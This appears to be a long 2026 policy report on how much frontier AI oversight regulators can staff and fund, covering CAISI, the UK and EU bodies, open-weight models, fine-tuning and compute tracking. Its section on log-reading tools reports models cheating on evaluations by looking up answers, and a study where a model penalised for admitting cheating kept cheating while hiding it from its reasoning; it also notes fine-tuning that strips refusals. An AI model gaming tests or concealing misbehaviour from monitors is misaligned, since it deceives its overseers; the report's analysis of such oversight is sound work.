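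Even a perfect trial can miss rare disasters. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug, because doctors report the early cases and the FDA can add a warning or withdraw the drug. But if Larkfield's testers watch 3,000 attempts at a cyberattack and all fail, the success rate could still be one in 1,000, and an attacker with enough computing power could make a million attempts. Carpenter and Ezell add that harm from AI may spread well beyond its users, whereas most drug side effects harm only the patient.

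Drug regulators did not always have good trials to rely on either. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, and required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that it worked. This helped make the modern trial routine.

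An AI regulator could encourage better evidence in the same way, by refusing approval until developers had run tests that other experts could repeat. But when Congress set its requirement for drugs in 1962, researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade, and the method already worked. AI testers still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks. If a law required proof of safety before anyone knew how to supply it, the regulator would have to refuse every model or approve some on weak evidence.

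## Whether today's government bodies can oversee even six companies

By the capacity formula given earlier, close oversight of six frontier developers takes about 130 experts. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can fund fewer than 45. Britain's AI Security Institute has many more, but it can't make companies show it anything. The European Commission can make companies open their models to inspection, but it has few people who could inspect them.

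### Staff, money and powers

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, counts $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISSI could employ between 29 and 43 people if it spent its whole budget on staff.

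The UK institute began work in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Body | Staff and money | Legal powers | What it examines |
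|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10–15 million a year, enough for 29 to 43 people | None over developers, only voluntary agreements | American models under those agreements, and Chinese open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, about $80 million a year | None over developers | Models before release, and research on safeguards |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists | The Commission can demand documents and access to models, restrict sales, and fine a company 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developers' safety documents, and their answers to questions after incidents |
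| California | No testing body under the law | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports, and developers' summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Little so far, because the law takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these bodies supervises developers closely today, but the earlier capacity formula gives a rough estimate of how many each could supervise. The formula allows 60,000 hours a year for shared work, such as building tests, and 24,000 for each developer. CAISSI's 43 people would have 68,800 hours, too few to cover the shared work and even one developer. If other organisations supplied every test and standard, CAISSI could supervise two. A hundred technical staff in Britain could supervise four. The EU AI Office could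 supervise five if everyone there were a frontier expert, but its staff also handle the rest of the AI Act and programmes to promote AI. Caputo asked in 2025 how the office would spread its scarce resources across every general-purpose model it might have to assess. That year the office offered outside organisations contracts worth about €9 million to help with testing, including for cyberattack and loss of control.

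Developers' own safety teams are not necessarily larger. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that departures had cut the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to 16. Developers seldom publish such figures, and the teams may have grown a lot since. But a safety team of 16 at one company can know far more about that company than a hundred officials who divide their time among six, because its members see the logs every day and can ask the engineer who wrote the code.

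### CAISSI in the autumn of 2026

Much of CAISI's trouble in 2026 came from turnover in its leadership, not from the number of companies it had to watch. In April, according to ABC News, the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would fill in. In November Raman was still doing both jobs.

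The centre also lost some of its independence. After the press reported in June that the administration had told it to stop publishing test results, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it keep publishing them. In his letter, Budd pointed out that President Trump's June order gave the classified tests of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations.

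The Associated Press's November report that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research is slightly too strong. NIST's news page for the centre includes assessments, published after the reported order, of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the recent assessments the page names are all of Chinese models, so the public can learn more from the centre about Z.ai, which makes GLM, than about OpenAI.

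In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

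Government supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's problems but didn't get them fixed, and a tester whose findings go straight to the White House may have a better chance of stopping a launch. Some people also told the Associated Press that reporting to the White House might bring the centre more money. But the White House promotes the American AI industry, and critics fear it could soften or bury findings that embarrass a company. Outsiders could check for this if the centre published its results, even after a delay.

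The US government as a whole can do more than CAISI's budget suggests. The NSA, which helps lead the reviews of new models, employs many hacking experts, though it doesn't say how many work on AI. It is less clear that the NSA could judge whether a model helps someone make a virus, or whether a developer's AI agents are escaping human control.

### Pay, hiring rules and clearances

Lack of money is CAISI's easiest problem to solve. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal centre needs. IFP estimates that a fully equipped one would need $84 million, about the price of one F-35. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even Kratsios said in January that it could "certainly benefit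 from more resources", FedScoop reported.

The main tasks in IFP's larger budget cost $52 million. At $350,000 a person, that would pay for about 149 people, almost exactly the size of the illustrative regulator that could oversee seven developers. But they would also have a lot of other work, including testing foreign models, discussing international standards and briefing the rest of the government.

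Hiring 149 suitable people on government terms is harder. In 2025, the ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in Washington, while Anthropic advertised safety research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares. The British institute's advertised pay for technical staff went up to about £145,000. Paying 150 American experts $300,000 more each would cost $45 million a year, which is very little for a government, but the pay scale doesn't allow it. IFP points to special scales for senior scientists, which start to close the gap but stopped at about $225,000 in 2025.

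Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has recruited top technical people into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. Early access to the best models and the chance to publish are probably part of the attraction. If so, CAISSI may have lost recruits as well as public trust when it was ordered to stop publishing, and a larger salary budget would only partly make up for that.

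Other rules shrink the pool further. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, and EU institutions mainly hire EU citizens, while many leading AI researchers come from elsewhere. US officials also cannot work on matters that affect their investments. An engineer who leaves Anthropic with shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. With only six developers to oversee, staying out of those decisions could keep the engineer from the work they know best.

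Officials who handle classified tests also need security clearances. CISA, one of the bodies responsible for those tests, was trying to rebuild its workforce in September 2026 after cuts the year before, and about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Most of them presumably would not work on AI. But a recruit who waits six months for clearance would miss about eleven new models from a developer releasing at Google's autumn pace.

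### What companies let officials see

The UK institute depends on companies' goodwill, and it briefly lost some of it in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted the systems to be secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

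The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports. The institute may have missed very little in that time, but it had no legal way to object, and more testers would not have given it one.

Even in ordinary times, testing before release starts late, because staff at the leading labs already work with stronger models than the ones on sale. A voluntary agreement may cover a model that Larkfield plans to release in six weeks but leave out the one its engineers started using last month. If the internal model is much better at hacking, officials who test only the release candidate will underestimate both what Larkfield can do and what a thief could steal.

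Companies also choose what to tell officials about the models they do share. IFP describes briefings to policymakers as infrequent and "sanitized", partly because the government has too few experts to ask for more. Access can differ between agencies. CISA, which helps defend power grids and water systems, still couldn't use Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected users.

Some laws now give government bodies access to companies' internal information. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and the office has no testers who could check them against the models. The European Commission can ask for more, including access to a model's source code, but it has to know which model to ask about.

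More access would not settle every question either. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read out part of a letter from the UK institute to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute has perhaps more experience of testing models for a government than any other body. If its experts don't know how to show that such a system is safe, hiring more of them will mainly help by speeding up research, and officials will have to decide on some releases without good evidence.

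### Borrowed staff and shared tests

An agency that can't hire fast enough can borrow people. IFP suggests borrowing staff from other federal agencies, which can keep paying their salaries, and making temporary appointments from universities and nonprofits. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers. These arrangements avoid most of the pay problem and let a regulator bring in a virologist for three months when it doesn't need one all year. IFP calls them piecemeal, and they suit testing better than supervision, because supervisors need to stay long enough to know a company.

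Borrowing staff from the developers would bring in the people who know the most about frontier AI, but an engineer on loan from Google would see OpenAI's secrets before returning to Google.

Agencies can also use tests built by others. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is a set of questions for measuring how much a model could help with dangerous chemistry, and using it saved the centre some of the work of building a test. Scale has a conflict of interest, because Meta, one of the six companies in the White House accord, bought 49% of it in 2025. The conflict matters less here than it would if Scale were judging Meta's management, because an outside chemist can fairly easily spot a biased set of chemistry questions.

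Countries could save more staff time by sharing the work of testing. Ten other countries have set up bodies like the UK institute, and several of them use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. If four governments each spend 1,000 hours testing the same Larkfield model, they spend 4,000 hours in total and mostly learn the same things. They could instead divide the work, with one testing for cyberattack risks, another for biological risks and so on, and each rerunning a small part of the others' tests to catch mistakes.

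The European and British bodies would complement each other especially well. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so in principle the Commission could demand access and British testers could do much of the testing. In practice, developers would object to sharing their secrets with another country, and the US government might object too. The September request shows how quickly the US government can interrupt this kind of cooperation. A country that gave up its own biology team because Britain had a better one could have no results when it needed them.

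### AI tools that read the logs

Reading is a large part of an evaluator's job. IFP describes staff reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked or failed because the question was faulty. AI models can do much of this reading. CAISI's research blog post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes using an AI tool to search records of the agency's own tests. The tool found models that had looked up the answers to hacking exercises online instead of solving them. Without it, officials might have overestimated those models' hacking ability.

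A monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without writing working code. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final answers. When the researchers penalised the model in training for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it there.

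The tool's value to a regulator therefore depends on the developer. Officials need access to the model's private notes, which companies often withhold from customers, and they need to know whether training has taught the model to leave signs of misbehavior out of them.

Even a good monitoring tool leaves people with many alarms to check. Larkfield's agents, in the earlier example, complete 100,000 tasks a day. Suppose ten of these are seriously harmful, and a tool catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. An evaluator then gets about 1,010 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 168 hours, or 21 people working full time. If the tool flags only 0.1% of harmless tasks, two or three people can check them all. A regulator should therefore weigh a tool's false alarm rate as heavily as its detection rate.

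The tools would let a regulator oversee more developers, though not as many as one might hope. If they halved the 1,000 hours of testing in each major review, the illustrative 150-person regulator could oversee eight developers instead of seven. If they also halved the 12,000 hours a year needed to understand each company, it could oversee twelve. The second saving is much less certain, because officials learn much about a company from meetings and private conversations, and someone has to decide whether a worrying result should delay a launch.

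The best tools come from the companies under review. If the regulator used Larkfield's model to read Larkfield's logs, the company could change the model or cut off access. The model might also judge its own work too favourably. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could often recognise its own summaries and rated them above other texts that human judges thought were just as good. Officials who suspect a model of hiding what it does would therefore learn little from using another copy of it to check.

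Governments are already becoming dependent in this way. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute and won't regulate either company, but a regulator that accepted credits on that scale would find the credits hard to replace. IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISSI, for example, leaves only about $6 million a year for computing power.

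A competitor's model avoids some of the bias, but Larkfield could reasonably refuse to let officials send its logs to Google's servers. The regulator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, which is probably good enough for sorting logs. But both are Chinese, and part of CAISSI's job is to look for hidden backdoors in such models. Running the model on a computer with no outside connection would stop a backdoor from sending Larkfield's secrets abroad, but not from making the model ignore certain log entries. Officials could have a second model from a different maker read the same logs, and plant fake incidents to see whether either model misses them.

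## Fine-tuners, deployers and users of open-weight models

Even if a regulator found enough experts to work inside all six developers, it would still know little about what other people do with AI models. A start-up might fine-tune a model and weaken its refusals without noticing. A water company might let a model run its pumps with no operator watching, and a criminal might use an open-weight model to hack into the water company's systems. Inspectors at the six developers would not deal with any of them, because none of them trains frontier models.

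The main objection to concentrating oversight on a few developers is that serious harm may start with people who modify, deploy or run models. A government that sends all its experts to the developers leaves those people unwatched. The experts' work at the developers may not last either, because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a downstream developer can remove the safeguards that a law made the original developer install.

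### Who can change what

How much the original developer can see depends mostly on who holds the weights. Larkfield keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through its interface. Customers send in training examples, and Larkfield trains and hosts the new version on its own computers, so it can read both the examples and the later requests. If Larkfield had published the weights, a customer could train the model on a rented machine without Larkfield seeing any of the training.

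A deployer usually doesn't change the model's weights but makes other important decisions. The water company writes the model's instructions, connects it to the pumps and decides whether a person must approve each command. Larkfield sees the requests, but it can't tell from them whether the pumps are real or part of a training exercise.

| Group | What they can change | What the original developer can see |
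|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuners of a closed model | Skills and behaviour, within the developer's limits | Training examples and later requests |
| Fine-tuners of an open-weight model | Anything, including safeguards | Nothing, unless they publish the result |
| Deployers of a closed model | Instructions, connected tools and human checks | Requests and answers, but not their effects |
| People who run an open-weight model themselves | Anything | Nothing |

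Nobody has a good count of any of these groups. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. In early 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reportedly held more than 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The total has presumably grown a lot since then, but it is a poor guide to the number of people, since one hobbyist can upload fifty models and a bank that fine-tunes a model for its own use uploads none. Download figures are no better, because a company's servers may fetch the same file every day, and a single copy can serve a million people or never be run.

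Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, which allows fine-tuning, grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by late that year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's interface for developers handled at the end of March. If a regulator spent just ten hours a year on each of 18,000 organisations, it would need 180,000 hours, which would leave the illustrative 150-person regulator no time for frontier developers.

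### What modification does to a model

Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training at low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, a team did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface, and OpenAI's checks did not catch it. Another team found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, so even a careful start-up might make a model more dangerous without knowing it.

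These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers of closed models have since worked on their defences. Safeguards on open-weight models are still weak. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, the safeguards hardly interfered.

Modification can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues studied techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These results show that a model can become much better at one dangerous task after its developer has finished testing it. The gains were on particular tests, however, so they don't establish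 that anyone can turn a weak model into a frontier one for 1% of the price.

There is less evidence of actual harm from modified models. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiable cases were "surprisingly scarce". Modified image generators have made deepfakes more realistic, and some people who make fake pornographic images of celebrities have plausibly used them. But news reports seldom mention whether the model had been modified, and victims can rarely prove that the harm depended on a modification. Cases may also be scarce because most people who want to misuse a model don't need to modify it.

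### Attackers with cheap models

The clearest recent harm comes from hackers. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software designed for authorised security tests that lets AI agents carry out break-ins. They combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. Hackers reportedly used one of these tools in a breach at the European Commission in October.

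The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and it thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. AI has made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that most hacking groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models because only the most capable states could build their own.

Overseeing developers could help with the resold accounts. A supervisor at Larkfield could ask how the company spots them and press it to close them sooner. Closed developers can already see and stop a lot of misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only the ones it knew enough about to analyse. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open-source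 ones to avoid monitoring. If supervision made closed models harder to misuse, more attackers would probably switch to open ones. Martin gives no figures for how many attacks used open models and how many used resold accounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the autumn's rise better account checks could have prevented.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers who switch to open models lose little capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

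The table compares this with four other measurements from 2026, taken from Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
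|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | January to May | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December | About 3 months |

The gap changes from week to week. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. AISI found that the hacking gap, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Lee and Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's range, but they used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened again.

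All these figures exclude models that developers have not released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger. But AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

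In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If open-weight models kept the same lag as before, they would catch up between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether they will.

The US government has little control over the gap. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's figures, a ban on American releases would have left the gap in December at 93 days, because the best open-weight model is Chinese. A ban would also have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and nobody can take the model away. Businesses that relied on open-weight models in June kept them when the government shut down Anthropic's models.

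### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Larkfield used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train its model, so a start-up would need more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of fine-tuning to become a provider. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Hardly any start-up could afford that much compute, and removing the model's safeguards would take far less.

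If the start-up can't be expected to know or estimate how much compute Larkfield used, a fixed threshold applies. The law firm Slaughter and May puts it at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it doesn't. Larkfield's secrecy would therefore lower the start-up's threshold about thirtyfold, which gives start-ups a reason to prefer models whose makers publish their training compute.

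A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most people could build on existing models without new duties. This also spares the AI Office thousands of files that it lacks the staff to review. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied use so little compute that they would fall far below the threshold.

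Deployers come under a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, anyone who changes an AI system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until late 2027 or 2028.

### Four ways to reach downstream developers

Williams and colleagues consider direct duties on people who modify models, duties on the original developer, voluntary guidance and liability in court.

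Direct duties would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification itself. To limit how many people have these duties, Williams and colleagues would cover only those who modify an already regulated model. They would also have to knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to think the result is too risky, such as a warning from the original developer. Anyone covered would have to register, then show that the original safety case still holds or that new safeguards make up for the change. Aviation regulators similarly require a company that fits new wingtips to an airliner to get a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft is still safe.

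Registration creates work for officials. If 10,000 people modified regulated models each year and 1% of them had to register, at 500 hours a file the regulator would need 50,000 hours, slightly more than it needs to oversee two frontier developers closely. Some start-ups would give up their projects to avoid the cost, and start-ups that fine-tune a closed model might not have enough access to test it properly. Criminals wouldn't register, but if failing to register were an offence, a prosecutor could charge them before they caused harm.

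Placing duties on the original developer keeps the list of regulated companies short. The law could require Larkfield to test what fine-tuning might do to its model, check who its customers are, block training on data about biological weapons and leave a margin in its safety case for likely changes. Chemical suppliers in the EU have similar duties. They must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose before selling certain ingredients for explosives, and they must report suspicious purchases.

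Larkfield can't foresee every modification, though, and it might protect itself by banning most of them or by storing its customers' conversations for months. It could also get around a badly written law by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the parent company isn't allowed to do. Most of these duties are impractical for open-weight models.

Voluntary guidance is the cheapest option and needs no new law. Governments can use it to test a rule before making it binding, and courts may consult it when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. But many downstream developers have little money or time for safety work, and nothing would make them follow the guidance.

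Liability can deal with risks that no regulator foresaw, and it affects only people whose models do harm. But victims have to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually without being able to inspect the model. And a two-person start-up could pay for only a tiny part of the damage from a disaster.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties on original developers in any new law, and, if modified models later cause enough harm, direct duties on those who modify them. This order suits a regulator with few staff because at first it adds no companies to monitor. It also means waiting for harm before imposing direct duties, which is easier to accept for a model that gives bad tax advice than for one that helps someone make a virus.

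### Replies to the objection

Defenders of developer oversight can reply that everyone downstream inherits the original model. Bommasani and colleagues draw partly on the history of the internet to argue that early design choices shape a technology long afterwards. If a supervisor persuades Larkfield to leave dangerous virology out of its training data, every start-up that fine-tunes the model starts with one that lacks that knowledge. Overseeing the developer helps with abilities that are hard to add later, but not with refusals that fine-tuning can easily remove. It also misses anyone who starts from a model made beyond the regulator's reach, such as Kimi. Deployers can still give a carefully made model too much control over their pumps.

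The capability gap also gives defenders time to prepare. Supervision can lengthen that time, as Wills argues, by giving officials early warning of new abilities. If they heard of Larkfield's water-utility result six weeks before launch, and an open-weight model caught up 93 days after it, utilities would have 135 days, enough to install software updates and change weak passwords but not to replace old control equipment.

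Defenders may also be slow to use the time they have. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers have issued fixes at record rates, but a fix can help attackers by revealing the weakness it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Once open-weight models have caught up, the time to prepare no longer protects against their users, and deployers who update slowly may still be exposed.

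Existing law covers many uses of AI, regardless of the model. Breaking into a water company is a crime with or without AI, and a bank's supervisors can ask about its chatbot. EU rules on transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content took effect in August 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The EU also widened its restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The agencies that enforce such laws often have their own inspectors, so enforcement takes little time from the experts who oversee frontier developers.

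This reply works best for deployers, who have addresses, customers and often a licence that can be revoked. It works badly against anonymous attackers abroad, and it can miss a fine-tuner who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result without using it. A British bill from 2025 addresses one such case by making it an offence to optimise AI models for creating child sexual abuse material.

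Open-weight models have many users but few large hosting platforms, so a regulator could focus on the hosts. It could ask Hugging Face to remove a model whose safeguards someone has stripped, or to keep records of which model each version came from. Food companies in the EU keep similar records of whom they bought from and sold to, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient. Cloud companies could also check their customers. But removing a popular model from one website achieves little once others have copies, as Meta found when its LLaMA weights spread within a week. Controls on hosts also miss people who run models on their own machines. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

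### Which risks developer oversight can reach

Close oversight of developers can cover dangers inside those companies, such as stolen weights, staff who misuse an unreleased model and AI agents that escape from a test. It is also the best way to learn of a new ability before anyone else has it. It partly covers people who fine-tune or deploy a closed model, because regulators can require the developer to monitor them and cut off their access. It can also cover a domestic developer's decision to publish its weights, though officials should test such a model as if it had no safeguards.

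Supervision of American frontier developers cannot control models that people have already downloaded or that foreign developers publish. A water regulator is also better placed than an official at Larkfield to judge whether a water company should trust a chatbot with its pumps. In hacking, where the evidence of harm is clearest, anyone can already download a model only months behind the best, so even perfect supervision of six American companies would leave much of the danger in place.

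The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Yet these are the easiest models for a government to test, because officials can download them without asking the developer. The illustrative 150-person regulator would have 36,000 hours a year left after closely overseeing six developers. It could spend 1,000 hours testing each of the 20 leading open-weight models and the other 16,000 helping hospitals, banks and utilities act on the results. The tests would show defenders which attacks to prepare for first, though they wouldn't stop anyone from using the models.

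## Monitoring computing power instead of developers

If frontier developers became too numerous to oversee closely, a regulator could watch the companies that supply their computing power. Every large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make those chips or rent them out. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59.

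Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, their owners can keep others from using them, and few firms supply them. Ideas have none of these properties. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

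### The supply chain

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Chip factories use these machines to make processors for designers such as Nvidia. Large technology companies buy most of the processors, install them in data centres, and use them or rent them to customers.

The table combines figures from Sastry and colleagues with an ownership estimate from Epoch AI. Some of the figures are several years old.

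| Stage | Leading firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | The only maker |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% of contract production of the most advanced chips (2020) |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 90% of graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres (about 2023) |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of the world's AI compute together (end of 2025), up from 63% in early 2024 |
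| Very large data centres | Mostly the same companies | About 140 sites above 100 megawatts (2023) |

Nvidia's share of all AI compute is lower than the table suggests, because the 90% figure leaves out the chips Google designs for itself. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and relies mainly on those chips, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). China is also building its own supply. Chinese companies sold nearly 41% of the AI accelerator cards shipped there in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

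There are fewer firms at the top of the chain, but they know the least about how the chips are used. ASML knows which factories have its machines, but not whose models the chips will train. Even Nvidia may not know where a chip ends up, because its immediate customer can be a server assembler, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A regulator looking for developers would therefore learn the most from cloud companies.

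### Tracking chips

A chip register would work much like a land register. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique number, and every sale would go into the register with the new owner's name and the chip's location. Inspectors would then ask to see a random sample. If a company had secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 registered chips, an inspector who picked 60 numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Belfield would start with the register, add random audits and later build security features into the chips. Governments could also stop companies that broke the rules from buying new chips.

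The United States relies mainly on export licences. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption if the seller reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But officials can't use export licences to track chips that American developers buy and use at home.

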